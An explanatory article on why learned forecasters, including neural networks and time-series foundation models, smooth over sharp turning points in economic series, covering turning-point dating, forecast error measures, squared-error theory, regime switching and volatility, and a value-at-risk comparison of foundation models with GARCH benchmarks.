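# Why learned time-series forecasters miss sharp turning points in economic series, and what their errors reveal

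## Turning points, learned forecasters and how their errors are measured

Most economic series, including output, employment and inflation, alternate between rising and falling. A turning point is a date when a series switches from rising to falling (a peak) or from falling to rising (a trough). Many forecasts of these series now come from learned forecasters, which are models whose forecasting rule is fitted to data with few assumptions about its form. Neural networks are the best-known kind. Learned forecasters often track a series closely while it keeps its direction, but go wrong when it turns.

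A made-up index of factory output shows the pattern. It climbs by 2 points a month to a peak in month 5, drops by 3 points a month to a trough in month 9, then recovers. Each month, a simple forecaster makes its prediction by adding six-tenths of the latest monthly change to the latest value.

| Month | Outcome | Forecast made a month earlier | Error (outcome minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
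| 2 | 102 | – | – |
| 3 | 104 | 103.2 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 106 | 105.2 | +0.8 |
| 5 (peak) | 108 | 107.2 | +0.8 |
| 6 | 105 | 109.2 | −4.2 |
| 7 | 102 | 103.2 | −1.2 |
| 8 | 99 | 100.2 | −1.2 |
| 9 (trough) | 96 | 97.2 | −1.2 |
| 10 | 98 | 94.2 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 100 | 99.2 | +0.8 |
| 12 | 102 | 101.2 | +0.8 |

The forecast stays within a point of the index up to month 5. In month 6 it keeps rising to 109.2, above the index's highest value, while the index falls to 105. The forecast peaks in month 6 and reaches its low in month 10, in both cases one month after the index.

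### How economists date turning points

The peak is easy to find in a series as tidy as this one. Real monthly data are so choppy that a mechanical search for highs and lows would turn up mostly brief fluctuations, as Mintz (1969) observed in *Deviation Cycles*. Bry and Boschan (1971), in *Programmed Selection of Cyclical Turning Points*, described a computer program that avoids this problem by looking for cycles in a heavily smoothed version of the series and then working back to the turning points in the raw data.

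The program first replaces extreme values, such as the output of a month with a big strike. It then takes a twelve-month moving average and marks a month as a tentative peak if it is higher than each of the five months before and after it, or as a tentative trough if it is lower. Peaks and troughs must alternate, so when two peaks occur in a row, the program keeps only the higher one. It then searches near each remaining turn for the matching high or low, first on a more flexible fifteen-month average, then on a short average of three to six months, and finally in the unsmoothed series. It discards any full cycle shorter than fifteen months, any single rise or fall shorter than five months, and any turn within six months of either end of the data. It would discard the fall in the made-up index, which lasts only four months.

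Bry and Boschan did not think they were discovering "true turns", since some of the rules are arbitrary and reasonable investigators could disagree. In their test series, bituminous coal output from 1914 to 1938, the program dated a trough to April 1922, while earlier analysts had dated it to July. The same uncertainty affects any score that counts the months by which a forecast misses a turning point.

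For the US economy as a whole, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates turning points by judgement. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks at six monthly measures, including payroll employment, industrial production and real income, and gives them no fixed weights.

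Both methods work only in hindsight. The program accepts no turn in the last six months of data. The committee waits until it has no doubt and the routine data revisions are in. Since its creation in 1978, it has announced peaks four to 12 months late, with an average of just over seven, and troughs eight to 21 months late, with an average of about 15. In 1991 and 2020, it announced the peak after the recession had ended. Pagan (2020) points out that a variable that labels each month as expansion or recession depends on future observations, so researchers need to use it with care. A month's label can depend on events six months later, which nobody forecasting in that month could know.

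Different series also turn at different times. US unemployment reached its low in May 2007, seven months before the business-cycle peak, and kept rising for four months after the trough of June 2009. There are few turning points to learn from. In the NBER's chronology, recessions between 1945 and 2020 lasted 10.3 months on average and expansions 64.2 months. The latest peak and trough it lists are February and April 2020.

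### Jumps, breaks and volatility

Several other things can throw a forecast off, and on a chart they may look much like a turning point.

A one-off jump is a movement that soon reverses and leaves the underlying direction unchanged. US unemployment rose in the second half of 1959 because of a steel strike, but Bry and Boschan do not count this as a cycle because the rise was too short and too small. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the series, such as a shift in its average level. US consumer-price inflation averaged about 7 per cent in the 1970s and about 3 per cent in the 1990s, so a model that had learned to expect a return to the 1970s average would have forecast too high year after year. In a spell of high volatility, unpredictable movements are typically larger in both directions. The S&P 500 index of US shares rose almost 12 per cent on 13 October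 2008 and fell 9 per cent two days later.

Different kinds of instability can overlap. The first half of 2020 brought a peak, a trough and enormous volatility within a few months. They still need to be distinguished, because a model that failed to adapt to a new average has a different fault from one that met an unusually large shock. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, note that classical econometrics treats each kind separately, whereas modern systems tend to treat them together by rescaling the data, using long windows or training on many series. They think these methods can help but do not replace an explicit account of what has changed.

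### How a learned forecaster works

A window of past values goes in, say the last 24 months, and a forecast for one or more future months comes out. In between sits a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train the model, a computer runs the formula over past windows whose outcomes are already in the data, squares each gap between outcome and forecast, and averages the squares. It then changes the parameters a little in whatever direction lowers that average, and repeats. For a single series, the quantity it tries to make small is

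$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\bigl(y_t-\hat{y}_t(\theta)\bigr)^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the outcome, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast, $\theta$ the parameters and $N$ the number of training forecasts. After training the parameters stay fixed, at least until the next refit, and only the window moves.

The forecaster in the table is a miniature of this, with a two-month window and one parameter, $b$:

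$$\hat{y}_{t+1}=y_t+b\,(y_t-y_{t-1}).$$

Over months 3 to 12, the squared errors add up to 60 if $b=0$ and 50 if $b=1$. Their sum is smallest, at 39.6, when $b$ is about 0.58, which is the source of the six-tenths. A lower $b$ would shrink the two large misses but increase the error in the eight months when the index kept its direction. The fitted value balances these errors because minimising squared error moves a forecast towards the conditional mean, the average of possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

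Larger models differ mainly in the formula. A recurrent network processes the window one month at a time, updating a running summary. A transformer calculates new weights for the past months in each window, so the same fitted model can draw on different months in a calm period and in an inflationary one. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which sorts windows into groups by yes-or-no questions ("did output fall last month?") and returns the average training outcome for the group. A random forest averages its trees, so it cannot forecast a value higher than the highest outcome in its training data.

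Foundation models for time series are large networks trained on many unrelated series and then applied to new ones with little or no further training. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, and that some further training on the target data consistently improved their forecasts. These models are developing quickly. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) cites Google's TimesFM-3, which appeared on 31 August 2026. Chen and Wang report that on GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, three slightly older foundation models had about half the loss of a naive seasonal forecast, while an automatically chosen classical linear model had 91% of the naive forecast's loss. It is less clear how far such results carry over to economic data. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting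 Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) points out that most comparisons use electricity, traffic and retail series, which are longer and less noisy than GDP.

### Measuring the errors

An error means little without something to compare it with. The usual yardstick is the persistence forecast, which says that the next value will equal the last one observed:

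$$\hat{y}_{t+h}=y_t.$$

Here $h$ is the horizon, the number of periods ahead. On a chart, the persistence forecast is the series moved $h$ periods to the right, so it always turns exactly $h$ periods late. Still, Jetwiriyanon and colleagues cite a long line of studies in which forecasts of GDP growth more than a quarter or so ahead seldom beat it. Carrying forward the last growth rate, rather than the last level, means extrapolating the level, as the made-up forecaster does with $b=1$, so "persistence" can name two quite different forecasts of the same economy.

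A second simple rival is the AR(1), in which a series moves a fixed fraction of the way back to its mean each period:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1}=\mu+\phi\,(y_t-\mu).$$

With the mean $\mu$ set at 102 and $\phi$ at 0.8, the forecast moves a fifth of the way back to the mean each month, so after the peak of 108 it is 106.8.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error (the MSE), so it gives large misses more weight. Relative RMSE divides a model's RMSE by that of a benchmark, here persistence, so a value below 1 means the model did better. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), divides the MAE by the average one-step persistence error in the training data. All scores below cover months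 3 to 12.

| | Made-up forecaster | Persistence | AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.56 | 2.40 | 2.16 |
| RMSE | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Relative RMSE | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| MASE | 0.66 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Error in month 6, after the peak | −4.2 | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| Error in month 10, after the trough | +3.8 | +2.0 | +0.8 |

The made-up forecaster ranks first on all four overall measures but last in both months when the index changed direction. It beats persistence by 35 per cent on MAE but only 19 per cent on RMSE, because squaring gives more weight to those two misses.

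The AR(1) has the smallest errors at the turns, but that hardly means it predicted the peak. It forecasts a fall whenever the index stands above 102, and it had already forecast falls for months 4 and 5, when the index rose. A forecaster can have smaller errors than its rivals around a turning point without predicting the turn, and vice versa.

A MASE of 2 means that a model's errors are, on average, twice the size of the average one-step persistence error in the training period. It does not show that the model did worse than persistence in the test period, which may have been more volatile. In this example, the training data are the same twelve months, whose average monthly change is 2.36 points. Persistence scores 1.02 rather than exactly 1 because that average includes the rise into month 2, for which there was no forecast. If the training data had stopped at month 5, the average change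 would have been 2, and persistence itself would have scored 1.29 over the remaining months.

Averages over several series can also hide differences in accuracy between them. Chen and Wang forecast US inflation, industrial-production growth and the federal funds rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. One of their transformers had a lower RMSE than a penalised linear regression in seven of the eight comparisons on inflation and production. Its average relative RMSE was still worse, 0.987 against 0.795, because it did badly on the interest rate. One month ahead, its error on that series was 0.63 percentage points, against 0.25 for the regression.

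### Data revisions and back-tests

Statistical agencies revise outcomes after publishing them. In November 2026, Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) reported that an annual revision had cut growth in US industrial production since January 2025 by about 1.4 percentage points, while new GDP figures had added 0.9 points to annualised quarterly growth. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues note that revisions to early GDP releases sometimes reverse the sign of growth. This matters a great deal around a turning point. If the statistical agency had first published 108.5 for month 6 of the made-up index and only later cut it to 105, a forecaster at the end of month 6 would have seen a series that was still rising. Economists call the version of a dataset available on a given date its vintage.

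Most evidence about learned forecasters comes from back-tests. The researcher picks a past date, withholds everything after it, fits the model, records its forecasts and moves the date forward. Chen and Wang first fitted their models to data up to December 2014 and used forecasts made between then and December 2018 to choose the settings. They then froze the settings and scored forecasts for 2020 to 2024, refitting the models each December. They used revised data retrieved in November 2026, and say that the exercise does not reconstruct what a forecaster could have seen at the time. Models in such a test work from cleaner figures than anyone had in, say, March 2020. Foundation models also carry a risk of leakage, which means that their training data may contain information a forecaster could not have had at the time, possibly including the outcomes under test.

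## Theory: why the most accurate forecast is smoother than the series

The forecaster of the made-up factory index accepted two large errors at the turns in exchange for small ones in the other months. A much better model would involve a similar trade-off, because it comes from squared error and the uncertainty of the future. Even if an economist knew the exact probability of every future value given today's data, her best single forecast would still be smoother than the series.

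### The forecast that minimises squared error

Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X$ the data available when the forecast is made, and $m(X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ the conditional mean. The error of any forecast $f(X)$ splits into two pieces:

$$Y-f(X)=\bigl(Y-m(X)\bigr)+\bigl(m(X)-f(X)\bigr).$$

Squaring this and averaging over all the outcomes that could follow the same data gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f)^2\mid X\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)+\bigl(m(X)-f(X)\bigr)^2.$$

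The cross term, $2(m-f)\,\mathbb{E}[Y-m\mid X]$, is zero because deviations from a mean average out to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The second is zero only when $f=m$, so the conditional mean is the only forecast that minimises expected squared error. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, also proves that the best forecast of a whole path of future values under the same loss is the sequence of conditional means for each period.

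More training data or a better formula can shrink the second term. Nothing computed from the same data can shrink the first.

### Why the best forecast varies less than the outcome

The outcome is the conditional mean plus a surprise, and the two are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. This is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(m(X)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr].$$

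The left side is the variance of the outcomes. The first term on the right is the variance of the ideal forecasts across dates, and the last term is the average uncertainty that remains after the forecaster has seen the available data. If any uncertainty remains, the ideal forecasts must vary less than the outcomes. Statisticians call such forecasts under-dispersed.

Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, express the remaining uncertainty as a share of the total and call it the conditional uncertainty gap. At horizon $h$ it is

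$$\mathrm{Gap}_h=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y_h\mid X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_h)}.$$

The gap is 0 when the past determines the outcome exactly and 1 when the conditional mean is constant. In between, the standard deviation of the ideal forecasts is $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{Gap}_h}$ times that of the outcomes.

If a series follows the AR(1) process from the previous section, with a mean of 102 and $\phi=0.8$, its gap at horizon $h$ is $1-\phi^{2h}$, which grows quickly with $h$.

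| Months ahead | Gap | Standard deviation of ideal forecasts, relative to outcomes | Ideal forecast when the series stands at 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 106.8 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 105.1 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 103.6 |
| 12 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 102.4 |

The series goes on swinging as widely as before. Only the forecasts flatten, and a year ahead they are almost a straight line.

Imperfect forecasts gain from the same flattening. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) considers an outcome with mean 0 and variance 1, and a forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the outcome. The MSE is then $1+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma$, which is smallest when $\sigma=\rho$. A network whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome therefore minimizes squared error by making its swings half as large as the real ones.

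### The accuracy–realism theorem

Green and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. A model's forecasts are realistic, in their sense, if the histogram of all its forecasts at one horizon matches the histogram of all the outcomes. Their theorem covers deterministic forecasts, meaning rules that always give the same forecast for the same data. If the outcomes have a finite, non-zero variance and the gap is above zero, no such rule can both minimise MSE and match the distribution of outcomes.

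The proof uses only the two results above. The conditional mean is the unique minimiser of MSE. By the law of total variance, a positive gap makes the variance of the conditional mean strictly smaller than that of the outcomes, so their histograms differ even though they have the same centre. A forecast that matches the distribution of outcomes must have their full variance, so it cannot be the conditional mean and its MSE must be higher. The argument applies to any type of model, however it was trained.

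Green and colleagues also show that adding a random element to a forecast cannot lower its MSE below that of the conditional mean.

How much accuracy does realism cost? Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the exact price for image restoration, where the same conflict makes the most accurate reconstructions look blurred. Write $D^*$ for the lowest possible MSE and $P^*$ for the distance between the distribution of the conditional mean and that of the outcomes. The lowest MSE available to a forecast whose distribution lies a distance $P$ from the outcomes, with $P$ no larger than $P^*$, is

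$$D(P)=D^*+(P^*-P)^2.$$

A perfect match ($P=0$) can be achieved with an MSE at most twice the minimum. Drawing one possible future at random from the true distribution gives a perfect match with exactly twice the minimum MSE.

For the AR(1) with normally distributed shocks, the formula implies that a forecast with swings as large as those of the series has an MSE at least 11% higher one month ahead, 32% higher at three months and 87% higher at twelve. Multiplying every forecast's distance from the mean by a constant achieves this minimum, but it leaves the forecast's peaks and troughs on the same dates.

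The theorem explains why accurate forecasts look too smooth, but it applies only to the size of movements, not their timing. A forecast could match the distribution of outcomes perfectly and still miss every turning point, because the distribution doesn't depend on the order of events.

### A recession that may or may not come

Suppose that output grows by 2.5% a year in an expansion and by −2% in a recession. If the probability of recession is $p$, the mean forecast is

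$$2.5(1-p)-2p=2.5-4.5p.$$

At a recession probability of 40%, the forecast is +0.7%. It turns negative only when the probability passes about 56%. The median, which the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, stays at 2.5% until the probability reaches 50%.

Growth of 0.7% never occurs in this economy, but forecasting it gives an expected squared error of 4.9, compared with 8.1 for a firm forecast of expansion and 12.2 for a firm forecast of recession. In an example from *Lossless Compression* (Wan, Tian and colleagues, 2025), the next value is equally likely to be $\mu-a$ or $\mu+a$, and the best forecast under squared error is $\mu$, even though that value cannot occur.

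The example simplifies a well-known model in Hamilton (2016), *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, where growth has one average in expansions and another in recessions, plus random noise, and the economy switches between the two with fixed probabilities. Hamilton finds that in US data, a quarter of expansion was followed by another 95% of the time. An economist who was certain that the economy was expanding would therefore see a 5% chance of recession next quarter and, with the growth rates above, forecast growth of 2.3%.

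Forecasting further ahead does not produce a recession forecast. In Hamilton's formula, the forecast moves from its starting point towards the long-run average of growth as the horizon lengthens, and that average is positive if recessions are rare or short enough. If a recession has a 75% chance of lasting another quarter, long-run growth is 1.75%, and no forecast made with certainty that the economy is expanding falls below that figure at any horizon. Under the same assumption, the next-quarter forecast turns negative only once the data put the chance that a recession has already begun above 72%. An economist who knows the process exactly but observes only growth will usually recognise a recession after the peak and never predict one from a healthy expansion.

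Her errors will also look biased to anyone who studies only recessions. At a 40% recession probability, growth comes in 1.8 points above the forecast in an expansion and 2.7 points below it in a recession. These errors average to zero when weighted by their probabilities, but every forecast was too high in the recessions. Hajdini and Kurmann (2024) show in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* that even rational forecasters with full information make errors that depend on the regime, so this kind of pattern does not by itself show that a forecaster is incompetent.

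Economists' own forecasts are smooth in the same way. In April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, the median respondent to a Bloomberg survey saw a 45% chance of a downturn within twelve months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Economists Say Trade War Makes US Recession Almost a Coin Flip* (2025). The survey's growth forecast for the year was still 1.4%. A *Wall Street Journal* survey of 64 economists that month also gave a 45% chance, and Asia Business Daily's *Trump Tariff Boomerang... US Recession Probability Rises from 22% to 45%* reports that its forecast for growth over the year to the fourth quarter was 0.8%. The formula above gives 0.5% at that probability. The closeness is partly luck, because a survey average blends many people's views and a recession need not fill the whole year. Econbrowser's *WSJ Survey of Economists* (2025) notes that the average growth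 path in that survey stayed positive throughout, while one of the most pessimistic forecasts had two quarters of falling output.

Committing fully to one possible outcome increases the average forecast error when that choice is often wrong. *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999) shows for exchange rates that forecasts based on the true regime-switching model can have a higher MSE than a random walk. Small mistakes in predicting the next regime are enough to make them less accurate.

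### A fall whose date is uncertain

Sometimes the event is certain and only its date is in doubt. Suppose an index will fall from 100 to 90 in a single step and then stay there, and the step is equally likely to come in period 3, 4, 5 or 6. By period 3 there is a one-in-four chance that it has happened, so the conditional mean is 97.5. By period 4 the chance is one in two, and so on. The best forecast for the six periods is

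$$100,\ 100,\ 97.5,\ 95,\ 92.5,\ 90.$$

Every possible future contains a cliff, and the best forecast is a ramp. Here is how it compares with two alternatives, with the errors added up over the six periods and averaged over the four possible dates:

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Sharp fall in period 4 | 100 | 10 |
| No fall | 250 | 25 |

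Updating the forecast each period helps only partly. As long as the index has not fallen, the forecast for the next period goes from 97.5 to 96.7, then to 95, and reaches 90 only when period 6 is the only possible date left. If the index falls earlier, the forecast made just before the fall predicts at most half the drop.

A temporary dip is even harder to forecast. Suppose the index drops to 90 for only one period, again in period 3, 4, 5 or 6 with equal chances. The conditional mean is now 97.5 in all four periods, which makes a shallow, flat trough. A forecast that predicts a one-period dip but puts it in the wrong period is penalized twice, once where it predicted the dip and once where the dip occurred. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast with a full-sized dip in period 4 has an expected squared error of 150, compared with 100 for a flat forecast of 100 made without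 knowing that a dip was coming.

The flat line still beats the better-informed forecast under absolute error in this case, with an error of 10 against 15 for the full-sized dip. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) describes the same problem with household electricity use, where a forecast that gets the height and length of a peak right but places it half an hour early can score worse than a flat one.

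### Random walks and forecasts that seem to lag

In a random walk, each value equals the last one plus an unpredictable change with mean zero:

$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\varepsilon_{t+1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{t+1}\mid y_t,y_{t-1},\dots]=0.$$

The conditional mean of the next value is $y_t$, so persistence is the ideal forecast. Its error, $y_{t+1}-y_t$, is the latest change in the series. Persistence forecasts always turn one period late, and because this lag is a property of the ideal forecast, it doesn't show that the model is reacting too slowly.

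In a simple random walk, the series rises or falls by 1 with each toss of a fair coin. Starting at 100, it might run 101, 102, 101, 100. The forecasts for those four periods, each equal to the previous value, are 100, 101, 102, 101, so they peak one period after the series does. After any rise, the next toss has an even chance of reversing it, so small turning points are common, and no information would help predict the next one.

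Andreoletti applies this to asset prices. Financial economists often assume that a price is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its current value, though its volatility may still rise and fall in spells. Under squared error, the best forecast of the price is then a flat line at the latest value, and the best forecast of the return is zero at every horizon. Real markets depart from this assumption a little, but Andreoletti reads the evidence as showing that any predictable part of average returns is weak and unstable.

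Forecasts of partly predictable series also lag. *Forecasting on the Accuracy-Timeliness Frontier* (Wildi, 2026) constructs a series in which each shock fades by a tenth of its initial size per period and vanishes after ten, then derives the forecast with the lowest MSE five periods ahead. That forecast has a correlation of about 0.51 with its target but 0.86 with the present value. This happens because the forecast can draw only on shocks that have already arrived, and those shocks also shaped the present.

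Wildi's remedy is to cap the forecast's correlation with the present and then make the forecast as accurate as the cap allows. This moves the forecast earlier but makes it less accurate. In the same example, his formula shows that reducing the correlation with the present to zero also cuts the correlation with the target from 0.51 to about 0.26. Anyone who values early warning above accuracy may accept that loss, even though the forecast is worse when measured by squared error.

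### Why flexibility can make matters worse

If the ideal forecast is flat, a model can add error by predicting any movement. Andreoletti compares two ways of forecasting $H$ future values of a series that equals its latest value plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each period.

One forecaster predicts a straight line using a single parameter, $a$. It multiplies the latest value by $a$ and repeats the result for every period. Training brings $a$ close to 1, and as the sample grows, the expected squared error over the path approaches its minimum, $H\sigma^2$.

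The other is flexible enough to reproduce its training data exactly. Andreoletti uses a nearest-neighbour rule, which searches the past for the window most like today's and forecasts whatever came after it. But what came after it was also a level plus noise. The rule copies the old noise into the new forecast, and because old and new noise are unrelated, their variances add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon_{\text{new}}-\varepsilon_{\text{old}}\rVert^2=H\sigma^2+H\sigma^2=2H\sigma^2.$$

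Any mismatch between the two windows raises the error further. More data can provide a closer match from the past, but that match still has its own noise, so the doubling remains.

In the coin-toss walk, the flat forecast is always off by 1, so its MSE is 1. The copying rule repeats an old toss, so it is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, which gives an MSE of 2. On a chart, the copying rule would look much better, because its forecasts rise and fall like the real series and it correctly predicts about half the reversals. But it also predicts just as many that don't happen. Its MSE is double that of the flat forecast because the old toss is, in effect, a random draw, and Freirich and colleagues find the same factor of two for a random draw from the true distribution.

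This result is less certain for neural networks. Andreoletti proves the doubling for nearest-neighbour rules and argues that a sufficiently flexible network can imitate them, but this does not show that training will produce such a network. He also shows in the same work that training converges on the flat forecast if the class of models contains that forecast and is restrained enough for training error to be a reliable guide to error on new data. A large network could end up near either result, depending on how much data it has and how strongly its training discourages memorising. The argument does establish that flexibility brings no benefit when the conditional mean is flat, a prediction that Andreoletti also tests on the euro–dollar exchange rate.

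### Would a bigger model or a different loss help?

A bigger model helps when the conditional mean has a shape that a smaller one cannot capture. Electricity use follows the hour, the season and the weather, and Andreoletti accepts that large networks do well on such series because the series have real structure to learn. A bigger model can bring its forecast $f$ closer to the conditional mean $m$ but cannot change $m$, so extra size stops helping once $f$ is close.

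Changing the loss changes which forecast is optimal. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the optimal forecast is the mean under squared error, the median under absolute error, and a quantile under a version of absolute error that weights high and low forecasts differently. A quantile is the value that the outcome falls below with a given probability. For the 10% quantile, a forecast that is too high is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) explains that the popular Huber loss, which squares small errors but not large ones, leads to a value between the median and the mean.

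In the recession example, the three targets behave quite differently:

| Recession probability | Mean | Median | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 40% | 0.7 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 52% | 0.2 | −2 | −2 |
| 60% | −0.2 | −2 | −2 |

The median avoids the impossible in-between values. It turns negative a little sooner than the mean but shows no sign of a downturn until then. In the uncertain-timing example, the median drops abruptly in period 4 or 5, which is why the sharp fall beat the ramp on absolute error, but the drop is still on the wrong date at least half the time. For the one-period dip, the median is 100 throughout, so absolute error favours a forecast that omits an event that is certain to happen.

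The 10% quantile reacts early, so it is useful to someone who fears recessions more than false alarms. But when the probability of a recession is 20%, four out of five of its warnings are false.

The mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error, so changing the loss after forecasts are made can reverse their ranking. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset and compared a forecaster who issued the true conditional mean with one who always forecast 0.05. The first had a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 versus 0.96). A forecaster with the same knowledge as the first could have issued the median and scored 0.86 if told in advance that absolute error would be used.

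A forecast of the full distribution preserves information that a single number loses. "A 60% chance of 2.5% growth and a 40% chance of −2%" clearly warns of a possible contraction, which the average of +0.7% hides. *The Hidden Future of the US Economy*, a 2010 Project Syndicate commentary, complained that forecasters could see a serious risk of a renewed slump and still publish 2% growth as their median or most likely outcome, which hid the risk from the people who needed to know. Training on the distribution also exposes errors that squared error misses. Wan and colleagues note that in their two-value example, a narrow bell curve around $\mu$ gets a near-perfect MSE but gives almost no probability to the only two values that can occur. A likelihood score severely penalizes this because it depends on how much probability the model gave to what actually happened.

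Many recent models predict distributions. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) surveyed the training objectives of 19 foundation models and found that, of the 15 that disclose a forecasting loss, only four use squared error or something close to it. For the other eleven, a smooth forecast line may come from which value a user chose to plot from the distribution. Plotting a single line still requires choosing between the mean, the median and a random draw, and Green and colleagues point out that each choice is just a different point on the same trade-off. A well-calibrated distribution can show a 40% chance of a turning point, but it doesn't make the turning point any less uncertain.

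The variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)$ is irreducible only for a given $X$, and better inputs can make it smaller. In the theorem of Green and colleagues, $X$ is a window of the series' own past. Suppose that an outside indicator, perhaps credit conditions, splits the months with a 40% recession risk into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 70%. The mean forecast is then 2.05% in the first group and −0.65% in the second. The forecast is now more variable but also more accurate, with an MSE of 3.0 instead of 4.9, and in the second group it turns negative before the recession arrives. Likewise, if a factory announces its closing date, the forecast can drop sharply on that date instead of declining gradually, and a very simple model that uses the announcement will beat any network given only past output.

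## Theory: what volatility and structural breaks do to forecast error

The typical size of economic shocks changes over time, and so does the average around which a series moves. Either change can produce a run of large forecast errors. Even the best possible forecasting rule makes larger errors when shocks grow. A shift in the average makes the rule itself wrong, so its forecasts are mostly too high or mostly too low until someone corrects the rule.

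### Volatility

In the AR(1) with $\phi=0.8$, the error of the ideal one-month forecast is next month's shock. If shocks double in size, its RMSE doubles, although the forecasting rule is as good as before. The errors of the persistence forecast also double once the larger shocks have fed into the series, so the relative RMSE stays at 0.95. The MASE, which is scaled by persistence errors from the training data, rises from 0.95 to 1.9 if the training period had only the smaller shocks.

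In financial markets, large movements tend to follow large movements, a pattern that economists call volatility clustering. The usual description of it is GARCH(1,1), which Bollerslev proposed in 1986. Each day's return is a random draw with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2$, and the variance changes from day to day:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+\alpha\,\varepsilon_t^2+\beta\,\sigma_t^2.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is today's return, $\omega$ is a constant, $\alpha$ sets how strongly today's movement affects tomorrow's variance, and $\beta$ sets how much of today's variance carries over. With $\omega=0.05$, $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.85$, the long-run variance is $0.05/(1-0.95)=1$, so a typical daily movement is about 1%. A 4% fall then has the following effect:

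| Day | Volatility ($\sigma_t$, %) | Return (%) | Variance for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −4.0 | 0.05 + 0.10 × 16 + 0.85 × 1.00 = 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.58 | +2.0 | 0.05 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.85 × 2.50 = 2.58 |
| 3 | 1.60 | −0.5 | 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 2.58 = 2.26 |
| 4 | 1.50 | +1.0 | 0.05 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.85 × 2.26 = 2.07 |

The equation squares the return, which removes its sign, so a 4% rise on day 1 would have given the same variance for day 2. This makes the size of the next movement partly predictable, but not its direction. The best forecast of the return is zero every day, and the expected squared error of that forecast rises from 1 on day 1 to 2.5 on day 2. A forecaster who publishes a 95% range should widen it from about ±2% to ±3.1% and keep it centred on zero. On average, the excess variance then shrinks by 5% a day and halves in about 14 trading days.

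### Do foundation models track changing risk?

Jheng, Tak and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Manage Risk?*, tested this on ten series of daily returns for stock indices and exchange rates from Romania, Poland, Czechia, Hungary and Bulgaria, with a test period from January 2018 to December 2025. The forecasters predicted each day's value-at-risk, a threshold that the return should fall below on only 1% of days.

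The comparison included three foundation models, used without further training: Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM 2.5 and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0. Each received data from the last 512 trading days. The main benchmark was GJR-GARCH, a version of GARCH in which a fall can raise volatility more than a rise of the same size, refitted daily to the last 250 days. A simpler benchmark, historical simulation, takes the threshold directly from the returns of the past 250 days.

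The researchers also calibrated the foundation models by shifting each threshold according to the model's errors over the previous 250 days. In the table, the violation rate is the share of days on which the return fell below the threshold, ideally 1%. The severity score should be near zero, and a negative score means the forecasts understated the size of the worst losses.

| | Average violation rate | Highest rate on any series | Average severity score | Worst severity score |
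|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.6% | 1.9% | −0.48 | −1.04 |
| GJR-GARCH | 1.6% | 1.8% | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.1% | 2.5% | −0.71 | −7.08 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.4% | 2.3% | −0.84 | −5.94 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.5% | 4.0% | −1.18 | −9.40 |
| Chronos-2, calibrated | 1.6% | 3.6% | +0.23 | −0.30 |
| TimesFM 2.5, calibrated | 1.6% | 2.0% | −0.65 | −2.11 |
| Moirai 2.0, calibrated | 1.4% | 1.6% | −0.55 | −2.19 |

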